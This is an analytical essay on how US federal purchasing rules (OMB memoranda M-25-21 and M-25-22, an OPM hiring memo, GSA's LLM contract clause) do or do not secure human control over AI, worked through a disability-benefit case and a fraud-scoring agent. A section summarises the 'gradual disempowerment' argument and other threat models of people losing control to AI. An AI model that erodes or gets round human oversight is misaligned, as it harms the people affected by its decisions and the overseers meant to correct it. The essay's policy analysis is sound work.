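# Government purchasing rules and human control over AI

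## How governments set the terms on which they buy AI

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from private firms. Local, state and federal governments get most of their AI systems this way, as Giulia Cusenza noted in a paper for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025). The terms of each purchase set out what the vendor must disclose, who owns the data and how the buyer may test the product. Governments have recently added rules on when an official must approve, supervise or be able to undo what an AI system does. In the US federal government, those rules come mostly from the executive branch and pass through several offices before a vendor signs a contract.

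### From statute to signed contract

The highest rules are statutes, which Congress writes. In statutes from 2020 and 2022, Congress ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, to write guidance on AI for federal agencies. Those orders bind the executive branch, not the firms that sell to it.

The President also issues executive orders, which are written instructions that bind executive branch agencies and that the next President can withdraw. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main order on AI and signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise its memorandum on buying AI, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

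OMB turns such orders into memoranda, which its director signs and addresses to the heads of agencies. Only the agencies have to follow them. A footnote in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the current memorandum on how agencies use AI, limits it to the agencies' own conduct and rules out any rights or obligations for the public. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call such documents "intermediate instruments". OMB has to write them specifically enough for an agency to act on and generally enough to fit both software that detects invasive bullfrogs and models that estimate a veteran's risk of suicide. Friedler contributed to the 2024 version while she worked at the White House, so the article's praise for these memoranda is partly praise for her own work. The memoranda are one of several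 sources of federal requirements on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, counted 94 government-wide requirements across five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents.

Procurement officials follow a separate set of rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). An interagency council writes the FAR, which binds contracting officers, the officials authorized to sign contracts for the government. Agencies then write their own supplements. The most important one for AI is the GSAR, issued by the senior procurement executive of the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA runs large standing contracts that other agencies order from.

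Changing a purchasing regulation is slow because it usually requires publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Agencies can act faster by issuing a class deviation, which lets contracting officers depart from the standing regulation before any formal rulemaking. In a January memorandum, GSA (2026) approved a set of deviations and left notice and comment for later. A month earlier, the Department of Commerce (2025) replaced fourteen of its purchasing memoranda with one class deviation that covered every revised part of the FAR.

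Vendors encounter these rules as contract clauses, standard text that the regulation requires contracting officers to use. GSA's clause on large language models, 552.239-7001, is one example. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), began by stating that "the contracting officer must insert the clause", and it took one of its definitions from OMB's memorandum on buying AI. By late June 2026, GSA had heavily revised the text and published it as a proposed rule. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that GSA intended the proposed clause for its government-wide contracts, so it would cover orders from many agencies. The clause could also apply to firms that never deal with the government, because the June draft had a flow-down, which requires contractors to pass the terms on to their own suppliers, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in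 *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*.

The individual contract comes last, and it binds the contracting officer and the vendor who sign it. Under GSA's conventions, a changed clause applies to solicitations issued on or after its effective date. A contracting officer may add it to an existing contract, but only "with appropriate consideration", which means that the vendor gets something in return. Older contracts can therefore keep older terms for years. Governments also acquire some AI without negotiating a contract. According to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government*, city employees buy cheap tools with purchasing cards, use free ones such as ChatGPT, or find that a vendor has added AI features to a product they already had.

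### Rules for the user and rules for the seller

OMB has two memoranda on AI in force, and commentators often confuse them. The use memorandum, M-25-21 (April 2025), replaced M-24-10 (March 2024) and governs how agencies may use AI, including AI they built themselves. The acquisition memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced M-24-18 (2024) and governs how agencies must buy AI.

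*The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (Lavi Ben Dor and Cary Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2022) describes a Texas court case about a school district that decided which teachers to dismiss partly on scores from a private firm's algorithm. When the teachers challenged the scores, the firm claimed trade secret protection over its method. The court accepted the claim, but reasoned that the district would fall short of minimum due process unless it found some other way for teachers to check their scores. The district had a duty to treat the teachers fairly, but the firm held the information the district needed and had no such duty. A term in the original contract could have required the firm to share that information.

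OMB's use memorandum has a milder version of the same problem. It requires agencies, not vendors, to test certain AI before deployment, even when the agencies have no access to the vendor's code, model or data. In that case, OMB expects them to query the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and collect the results.

One sentence of M-25-22, which Friedler and Selbst quote, connects the two memoranda. It requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices, the safeguards that the use memorandum prescribes for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Even so, M-25-22 is an instruction to buyers. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, classifies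 it as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector.

An agency can comply with a use rule by training its caseworkers, without any change to the vendor's software. If an acquisition rule requires a stop button, the vendor can comply by supplying one, even if nobody at the agency ever uses it.

### Delegation and human control in one benefits claim

Delegation, in what follows, means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. Human control means a person's real ability to understand, change, stop or reverse what the system decides or does. The word "real" is there because formal authority can come apart from control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026)

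 describes how an operator can stay responsible for the final decision while the system shapes the attention and confidence that go into it. A caseworker who must sign but has no time to read the file has authority and very little control.

Suppose an agency reviews a man's disability benefit every year, using a system it bought to read his medical file and estimate whether he still qualifies. This year the system recommends stopping his payments. OMB presumes AI to be high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits, and having a human sign the decision does not by itself take the system out of that category.

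Under an approval arrangement, the AI system's output is a recommendation. A caseworker reads it together with the file, and payments continue until she approves stopping them.

Under a monitoring arrangement, the system stops the payments itself. A supervisor watches the week's terminations on a screen, with unusual cases marked, and she can hold one case or switch the whole system off. The man loses his benefit unless she notices something about his case and intervenes.

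Under an appeal arrangement, the system again stops the payments itself, and the man gets a letter. Nobody looks at the case unless he knows he can object and does so. If he objects, a hearing officer reads the file and can restore the benefit.

OMB lets agencies combine these. It requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", a fail-safe where practicable, and timely human review with a chance to appeal where appropriate. Specialists use different terms, which only partly match these requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places the human "in the loop" (approval), "on the loop" (monitoring) or "over the loop", where a manager sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. That last role differs from an appeal because the manager would see an error rate across thousands of claims and might never hear of this man, whereas the hearing officer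 considers only his file.

### The worry about gradual delegation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they cannot run without them. Citizens pay taxes and staff government offices, where officials can use discretion or refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if AI takes over the work of government. This could happen without any system malfunctioning or seizing power. Each handover has a sensible motive, such as lower cost or a rival state that has already done it, and elections could continue while voters lose influence over the decisions that matter. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight among the remedies but expect it to serve mostly as a stopgap, since the more value is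 lost by keeping a safeguard, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this one, which assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats "accumulated delegation" as a possible route to disempowerment, but cautions that people delegate all the time and keep the means to change the rules. By its account, disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back.

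### The argument and its six premises

If delegation to AI grows with each purchase, the terms of purchase are an obvious place to limit it. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) made a similar proposal in *Procurement as AI Governance*. They described procurement as a form of "soft law" that promotes norms without legislating for the whole industry, and suggested that vendors who adapt to government standards could inspire a "broader diffusion of best practices". As they explain in an essay in The Regulatory Review, large contractors with public and private clients may find it more efficient to build all their systems to one standard, including those that no government buys, and the standard becomes normal as more vendors do so. They say government contracting has already nudged private firms in this way in data encryption and energy-efficient building.

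Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, group procurement with insurance, auditing and due diligence as mechanisms that give firms a financial reason to reduce risk, though they do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, see procurement as a way to make up for missing AI regulation, and think that even local governments can influence vendors if they act together.

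Ben Dor and Coglianese wrote mainly about transparency and fairness. Extending their reasoning to human control leads to the bolder claim that purchasing rules made without a legislative vote, and with little press or public attention, can set norms of human control that spread to private markets. This claim rests on six premises.

1. The rules demand human control. They have to require that a person can understand, change, stop or reverse what a system does, and encouragement is not enough.
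2. The demand reaches vendors. An instruction to agency heads has to become contract text that obliges a seller.
3. Agencies carry it out. Officials have to apply the safeguards to the systems they actually run.
4. The required review keeps people in control. The caseworker who signs has to be able to disagree with the system, and to do so when it is wrong.
5. What vendors build for government reaches private customers. This is spillover, a change in private products or conduct caused by a rule that binds only government purchases.
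6. The rules last. They have to stay in force long enough for vendors to design products around them and for customers to come to expect the result.

The claim about private markets depends on all six of these, but protecting the man with the disability benefit requires only some of them. The rules could still protect him even if their effects never reached a private customer, and The Regulatory Review essay counts reform confined to the public sector as a success in its own right.

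## What the US memoranda require of human control

The first premise was that the rules require human control, not just encourage it. OMB's use memorandum narrowly meets that standard. Since April 2025, it has required agencies to keep some form of human oversight over high-impact AI, but it lets each agency choose the form and does not reserve any decision for a person. Its predecessor, M-24-10 (OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), shares much of its wording but came closer to reserving some decisions for people.

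### When the safeguards apply

Most of OMB's requirements on human control apply only to certain categories of AI. In 2024 there were two, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organization that had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. In 2025 OMB merged the two into a single category, high-impact AI, and kept "a principal basis" as the main part of the test.

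Neither memorandum's list of definitions includes the phrase "a principal basis." The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, so an AI system's score might count as one even if staff also weigh other evidence. But according to a footnote in the 2025 memorandum, AI can be part of the process behind a high-impact decision without its output being a principal basis for it. OMB gives no measure for telling these situations apart, such as how often officials depart from the system's recommendation.

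OMB also lists uses that it presumes meet the threshold. The 2024 lists had fourteen entries for safety and fourteen for rights, while the 2025 list has fifteen in total. OMB removed voting infrastructure, industrial emissions, emotion detection, the monitoring of students, tenant screening and recommendations on child custody. Some of these uses can still be high-impact, since the definition covers access to housing and education and the list is not exhaustive, but OMB no longer presumes that they are.

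The trigger for the presumption also changed, though less visibly. In 2024 it covered any AI used to "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. In 2025 it covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category. Software that ranks job applicants for a manager significantly influences the outcome almost by design, but it is harder to say whether the ranking is a principal basis for the manager's choice. The agency would have had to answer that question even without a list. The presumption now establishes only that a subject such as hiring or asylum is serious enough, and the agency must still decide whether the AI plays a large enough part.

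Human sign-off does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact category. But OMB says only that a high-impact determination "is possible" with or without human oversight, so human review can still affect whether a system is classed as high-impact.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, issued a memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It had found that agencies were "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard, as its chief information officer wrote in *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*. OPM considers that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, assesses the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own work then supplies "the decision's own justification", according to a passage quoted in FedScoop's *OPM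 memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If officials approve the output without checking the underlying record, the use is high-impact, as MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reported.

OPM concluded that AI is generally not high-impact when it is used to write job announcements, help evaluate individual applicants, check files before an offer or analyze hiring data. It still expects AI used for final hiring decisions, promotions and discipline to be high-impact in most cases, according to Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026).

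Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that the safeguards would not apply to tools that summarize job candidates and make recommendations about them, which he said will have "a pretty big bearing on an employment decision".

OPM's approach is also somewhat circular, because it uses human control as the reason to exempt a system from rules meant to secure human control. An agency makes its finding on the assumption that officials will read the applications, and OMB's requirements to train those officials and monitor the system then no longer apply. OPM requires hiring actions to stay documented and auditable, and it tells agencies to keep validating their tools, but neither requirement would necessarily reveal that an official with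 two hundred summaries to review has stopped opening the applications.

### The seven minimum practices

Once a use is high-impact, OMB requires seven practices of the agency.

1. Test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in the development comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
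3. Monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible, to catch changes in the system or in how people use it.
4. Train and assess the operators, periodically and on the specific system they run.
5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

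Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", so the memorandum makes the practices a condition of using the system. M-24-10 had the same sanction, with a deadline of December 1, 2024, which OMB could extend by up to a year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time.

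The 2024 practices were stricter in places. Agencies had to review each covered system at least once a year and after significant modifications, and they could not use AI whose benefits failed to "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. Agencies still record expected benefits and possible harms in the 2025 assessment, but OMB no longer requires the benefits to outweigh the risks. An agency must stop using a system if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". This test is less strict because a system can have well-managed risks and still do very little good.

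### The oversight duty in 2024 and in 2025

The provisions on oversight have nearly the same heading in both memoranda. Their content differs.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Identify decisions that the AI may not take "without additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability" | Ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases" |
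| When the agency needs a fail-safe | When immediate human intervention in such a decision is not practicable | "When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| What operators need training in | Interpreting and acting on the output, and combating problems such as automation bias | Interpreting and acting on the output, and managing associated risks |

M-24-10 required agencies to identify, for each covered use, any decisions that the AI system could not make without a person. M-25-21 dropped this requirement, so an agency can comply by describing its oversight in general terms, without specifying which decisions the system may not make alone.

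The 2024 version was weaker than it may appear, because OMB did not name the forbidden decisions and an agency could have gone through the exercise and found none. The 2025 duty is broader in one respect, because it requires suitable oversight of every high-impact use, not just of the decisions an agency has picked out. But "suitable" is vague enough that either approval or monitoring, as in the disability claim, could pass. OMB also does not specify how much time the person should have, what information she should see, or how many cases one supervisor can cover.

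The fail-safe requirement changed more between 2024 and 2025 than its wording suggests. In 2024, if a decision called for human involvement but nobody could intervene quickly enough, the system had to have a fail-safe to limit the damage in place of human intervention. In 2025, a fail-safe is required only where it is practicable and fits how the agency already works, so an agency with no such practice can argue that it need not start one. OMB does not define "fail-safe" in either list of definitions. The term could cover an off switch, a limit on how many actions a system may take in an hour, or a rule that reverses an action unless a person confirms it.

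In a footnote, OMB gives the example of an AI safety mechanism for which waiting for human approval would be impracticable because it may have to act at once to prevent harm. The agency must still work out what oversight is appropriate. Oddly, the example is about human approval, although the footnote is attached to a sentence about when a fail-safe is impracticable.

The training row also matters for human control. In 2024 OMB defined automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated system's suggestions and overlook evidence against them, and required training to address it. In 2025 OMB removed both the definition and the reference. An agency may still teach the subject under "associated risks", but it doesn't have to.

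### What OMB dropped and what it kept

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the new memorandum as ending "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" while keeping strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called it a "more flexible, agency-driven model" with elements similar to the earlier guidance. Both descriptions are fair to the internal procedures, which survived in outline, but people affected by a decision lost more of their protections.

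Under M-24-10, agencies had to notify a person when the use of rights-impacting AI led to an adverse decision about them. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information on the right to appeal. Agencies also had to give reasonable notice to people who interacted with a service that relied on covered AI and were likely to be affected by the AI. M-25-21 has neither requirement for AI in regular use. It does not override other laws, so a benefits program with its own notice rules must still send those notices, but the memorandum does not require them to mention AI.

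The option to opt out was also removed. In 2024, people could ask for a human alternative to rights-impacting AI where practicable. But agencies did not have to offer one for AI used solely to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or conduct criminal investigations, and they could waive the option if it would cause them undue hardship or make the service less fair.

The 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies to provide human review and appeal "where practicable", and the 2025 memorandum requires them "when appropriate". The 2025 duty covers all high-impact AI, whereas the 2024 version covered only rights-impacting AI, so on paper more people can ask for a review. But the 2025 memorandum drops M-24-10's requirement that an agency unable to offer an appeal create some other mechanism for human oversight of the AI.

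An appeal is weaker without the notice. Under the appeal arrangement for the disability claim, a person looks at the case only if the man objects. He can object to a missing payment without knowing that software was involved, but he is then less likely to ask whether the software misread his medical file, and a hearing officer may not think to check.

### Ways out of the minimum practices

An agency can avoid applying the practices to a listed use by finding that the use is not high-impact. In 2024 only the chief AI officer, the senior official each agency had to appoint to lead its work on AI, could make that finding. The finding required a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and the officer had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days. Since 2025 any "appropriate agency official" can make the finding and notify the chief AI officer in writing, which moves the decision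 closer to the office that wants to use the system. The chief AI officer may later overrule the finding and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the finding and the reasons for it, so far as law and government policy allow.

A waiver excuses the agency from one or more of the practices, but the use stays high-impact. The chief AI officer may grant one if meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must base the decision on a written assessment of the specific system, cannot delegate it, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary. Both memoranda have these rules. Under M-25-21, the officer recertifies each waiver every year, with no limit on renewals, and OMB receives a report but does not have to approve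 anything.

The chief AI officer has to promote AI and also decide whether a safeguard is too much of an obstacle, and these two jobs can conflict. The White House fact sheet redefined the officer as a "change agent" and advocate for AI, but M-24-10 had already required these officers to advocate AI's benefits within their agencies while managing its risks.

The exemption for pilot programs has the least definite limits. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is of "limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies it, but sets no maximum number of people or months. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in and out with sufficient notice. People in a pilot may therefore get notice and a chance to opt out that OMB does not require once the system is in full use. M-24-10 had no comparable exemption. It excluded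 AI that an agency was using solely to evaluate a possible purchase or to carry out the required tests, and it encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, with strong safeguards.

Neither memorandum covers AI that is a component of a national security system, which the government manages under other policies. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices for any of their AI, although OMB encourages them to. The Department of Defense has no such exemption, so the memoranda cover its AI unless it is part of a national security system. Unlike most agencies, however, the department does not have to list its individual AI uses in a public inventory.

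### One fraud model, used in two ways

Suppose a federal agency buys a machine learning model that scores each benefit claim from 0 to 100 for likely fraud. An investigator sees the score and decides whether to stop payment.

OMB's memorandum covers the model even though a vendor built it, because it applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire. Detecting fraud against government services is on the list of presumed uses, and the investigator's involvement does not exempt the model. But the presumption depends on whether the score is a principal basis for her decision, which depends on how she works. If she opens the file, compares it with the employer's records and stops payment because the wages do not match, the agency can reasonably find that the score was only a lead. If she stops every payment with a score above 90, the score plainly is a principal basis. Many real cases would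 fall between these, such as when she opens the file after seeing a score of 94. OMB leaves it to the agency to classify that case. Under OPM's test, the agency would consider whether she reviewed the record independently, but OPM wrote that test for hiring.

The score may also determine whose file she opens. If the agency holds payments while files wait in her queue, a claimant could go without money for weeks before any person has judged the claim. OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions, and its account of AI risk includes cases where it is unclear that a decision took place. There is a good argument that putting a claim on hold is a high-impact action, whatever the investigator later decides. Still, the agency judges whether the effect on the claimant is significant enough to qualify.

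If the model is high-impact, the agency has to test it, train investigators to use it and offer claimants a human review when appropriate. If an official finds that the model is not high-impact, the agency has to document the finding and publish a summary, but it does not have to follow any of the seven practices.

The same score would have been harder to exclude under M-24-10. The score would have had to "significantly influence" the outcome to trigger the presumption, and only the chief AI officer could have rebutted that presumption. If it held, the claimant would have received a notice, because OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of an adverse decision that required one. He could not have opted out, because of the exception for fraud detection.

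Now suppose the agency connects the model to an AI agent, a system that can carry out steps by itself, and lets it suspend payments. There is then little doubt that the use meets the threshold, because the agent acts on the output without a person's judgment and the suspension affects someone's access to a government benefit. OMB's definition of AI includes fully autonomous systems. Making the last step a simple rule, such as "suspend every claim above 90", would not exempt the agency. Software that follows only human-written rules is not AI under the memorandum, but the memorandum covers any function that relies on AI, and this rule relies on the score. The agency would have to apply the practices, obtain a waiver for those it could not meet, or call the project a pilot.

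The practices would not require a person to approve any suspension. The agency could have a supervisor check a sample every Friday and argue that this was suitable oversight. For a fail-safe, it could cap the number of suspensions per day or resume payment after ten days unless an employee confirmed the fraud. It could also conclude that neither measure was practicable or consistent with its existing practices. OMB's footnote on safety mechanisms would give the agency little support for skipping human approval, since a monthly payment can usually wait a day for someone to look at the file, but the footnote does not forbid it.

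The claimant is entitled to a timely human review "when appropriate", and the agency may use its existing appeals process. OMB does not say how many days "timely" means or whether payments continue during the appeal. Unless another law requires a letter, the claimant may first learn of the suspension when a payment does not arrive.

Under M-24-10, the agency would have had to consider whether the agent could be allowed to suspend a payment on its own. It might have decided to allow this, but it would have had to document how it had carried out its duty to consider the question. The 2025 memorandum covers the agent more clearly than it covers the score an investigator reads, but it still lets the agency allow the agent to go on suspending payments.

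### Changes since April 2025

As of early October 2026, there is no known OMB amendment to M-25-21 and no known OMB memorandum on AI agents. M-25-21 uses the word "agent" only in a reference to hazardous "biological agents". Its general definition of AI covers AI agents, and its oversight duty does not distinguish between a system that drafts a recommendation and one that can change a payment record.

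A further OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, covers the purchase of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Contracts must address compliance with the unbiased AI principles, and agency staff must have a way to report outputs that violate them. Vendors must supply acceptable use policies, user guides, and documentation on training, risks and test results, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. These documents could help an agency understand a model before trusting it with a decision. However, the reporting process deals with what the model writes, and an AI agent can suspend the wrong person's benefit without writing anything biased. The memorandum expires two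 years after its issue unless OMB's director provides otherwise.

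## How the requirement reaches a contract

OMB's use memorandum binds only agencies, so an agency that wants to bind a software company has to write the duty into a contract. The second premise, that the demand for human control reaches vendors, therefore depends largely on two texts. The acquisition memorandum, M-25-22, requires agencies to secure certain terms, and GSA's clause on large language models (LLMs) supplies standard wording for some of them. These terms mostly oblige vendors to make oversight possible, while the agency remains responsible for carrying it out.

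### What agencies must ask for

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, which is 180 days after OMB signed it. It also applies when an agency renews or extends an older contract after that date, so existing contracts come under it gradually.

OMB tells agencies to identify the uses they can reasonably foresee for a system before they choose a product, and to make a first judgment, as far as practicable, about whether any of those uses is likely to be high-impact. An agency has less bargaining power after it signs. If it learns only then that its new document search tool is helping to decide benefit claims, it has to ask for logs and test access from a vendor that has already won the contract. When practicable, agencies must also tell bidders in the solicitation that a high-impact use is planned or reasonably likely. They must then specify what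 documentation the vendor will have to provide, such as the information needed for the impact assessment.

The text of M-25-22 that AGORA reproduces has no model wording for the requirement that contracts secure the minimum practices, so the agency has to work out which practices require something from the vendor. In the disability case, the agency itself trains the caseworkers and holds the appeal, although the hearing officer may need the vendor's records of how the system handled the man's file. Human oversight is harder to turn into contract terms. An agency that wants a caseworker to approve each termination needs software that can wait for her approval. OMB does not list that feature among the required contract terms, so the agency has to think of it.

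OMB requires the contract to let the agency evaluate the system's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time this takes. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not be able to see it, since a vendor that knows the test cases can tune its product to pass them. Agencies may instead let the vendor run the tests, provided they monitor the work closely and get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

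The terms for later changes to the product are weaker. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies should also "consider, where relevant" requiring notice before a vendor adds AI features. For example, an update could allow software that drafts termination letters to send them too. Under M-25-22 alone, the agency might learn of this in advance only if an official had asked for notice when the contract was written.

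OMB wrote M-24-18, the predecessor of M-25-22, to accompany the 2024 memorandum on AI use. Akin Gump noted that the revision had to fit the president's policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House (2025) announcement quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". M-25-22 also sets a policy of buying American AI where the law allows.

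The main change for human control came through the cross-reference to the use memorandum, which means contracts must now secure the 2025 minimum practices. OMB has dropped the duties to notify people of adverse decisions and to offer a human alternative, so agencies no longer have to buy software that supports either. They can still ask for such software, and other laws will require it for some benefits programs.

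### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA released its first draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, as part of a planned update to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Vendors had until March 20 to comment, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). The draft covered contracts for any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and prohibited foreign AI components. It would also have given the government a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred systems from refusing requests based on a vendor's own policies. After industry objected, GSA left the clause out of the update, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

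The second draft appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on June 17. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3 and left open whether a class deviation, formal rulemaking or both would follow. GSA narrowed the clause to LLMs that process government data. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA also removed the ban on refusals, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that it pulled back from the broad license.

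GSA issued the final clause on September 28 as a class deviation, effective October 19. It publishes the text of its deviations on Acquisition.gov, the government's purchasing website, through its memorandum *RGO-2026-01* (2026). Contracting officers could use the clause before October 19 and may add it to existing contracts. According to MeriTalk, GSA plans to update its Schedule solicitations and send out mass modifications, which change many contracts at once.

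Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is supposed to follow. Until then, the deviation stays in force unless GSA rescinds it, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. As of late October 2026, no notice opening that rulemaking is known. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters on the earlier drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

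The first draft was called "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". The final title refers to safeguarding data within LLM systems. This is a fair description, since most of the clause concerns who may see, keep, move or train on government data, and a small part concerns human oversight. The first and final versions compare as follows.

| | March 6 draft | September 28 clause |
|---|---|---|
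| Purchases covered | Any "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Systems with an LLM as a material feature, if government data goes into the LLM or comes out of it |
| Human oversight | "A means" for oversight, intervention and traceability | "Commercially reasonable means" for the same three, suited to the contracted use |
| Record of steps | Summary of actions and decision points, reasons for choosing between models, and sources with links and excerpts | Summary of the steps the system records |
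| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor resolves performance problems | At any time |
| AI the contractor uses to do the work | Contractor discloses all of it within 30 days of award | Generally outside the clause if the agency neither receives nor accesses it |

### What the vendor has to supply

MeriTalk reported that the central term requires the LLM to give the government "commercially reasonable means" to oversee the system, step in and trace what it did. Grammatically, this puts the duty on the software, but the contractor signs the contract and must deliver a product that fits the description.

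GSA's March draft did not include the phrase "commercially reasonable". With those words in the clause, a vendor can argue that a control is too expensive to build or that no serious competitor offers it. If vendors succeed, ordinary commercial practice will help determine which controls the government gets. This is a problem for the larger argument that government purchasing will raise the standard in private markets.

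The term also ties the means of oversight to "the contracted use case", so the oversight required depends heavily on how the agency describes its purchase. If the agency orders a system that recommends whether to continue a benefit, subject to a caseworker's approval, the vendor can hardly deliver one that acts without that approval. An order for "an AI assistant for case management" is vague enough that the two sides could argue at length about what oversight it requires.

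A second duty applies when the system takes intermediate steps, such as reasoning, retrieving documents or acting as an agent. The vendor must make a summary of the recorded steps available on the user's screen, if there is one, and through a documented interface that other software can query. The same interface must give administrators an audit trail. In the disability case, the summary might list the medical reports that the system opened before it recommended stopping payment. If last month's specialist report is not on the list, the caseworker can see that the recommendation rests on an incomplete file. She might not learn why the system gave one report more weight than another, because the vendor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

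The duty covers the steps that the system records, so a product that records little will have a summary with little detail. GSA's March draft specified more of what the summary must include, such as the reasons for sending a task to one model rather than another. It also counted logs among the outputs that the government would own, but the final clause excludes logs and metadata, according to Mondaq (2026). An agency can consult the audit trail while it has the system, but its ownership of government data may not give it the logs when the contract ends. If the man appeals a year later, after the agency has changed vendors, the hearing officer may have no record to consult unless someone saved it.

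Contractors must also give 30 days' written notice before a material change such as replacing the LLM, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Notice matters because caseworkers learn from experience where a system tends to go wrong, and a new model can make that experience useless. If the company behind the model retires it, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of that company's notice and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. Separate rules cover emergency changes.

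FedScoop reported that the notice period is seven calendar days for changes that make a system materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, so the agency could have been using the worse version for some time before hearing about it. That draft would also have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the agency try a major new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days. A caseworker could then have run the same files through both versions, which would have been more useful to her than a written notice.

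The government can also suspend use of the LLM "at any time". In June, GSA had proposed allowing suspension only until performance issues were "satisfactorily addressed", which could have led to disputes over whether there was a problem and whether the vendor had fixed it. The final wording avoids those disputes, and it is the only term on human control that clearly became stronger during drafting. Suspension is still a crude way to control individual decisions, because it stops the tool for every user and does not restore a benefit the system has already cut off. If an agency has reassigned the staff who used to review claims, suspending the software may also stop the reviews.

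### Which purchases the clause leaves out

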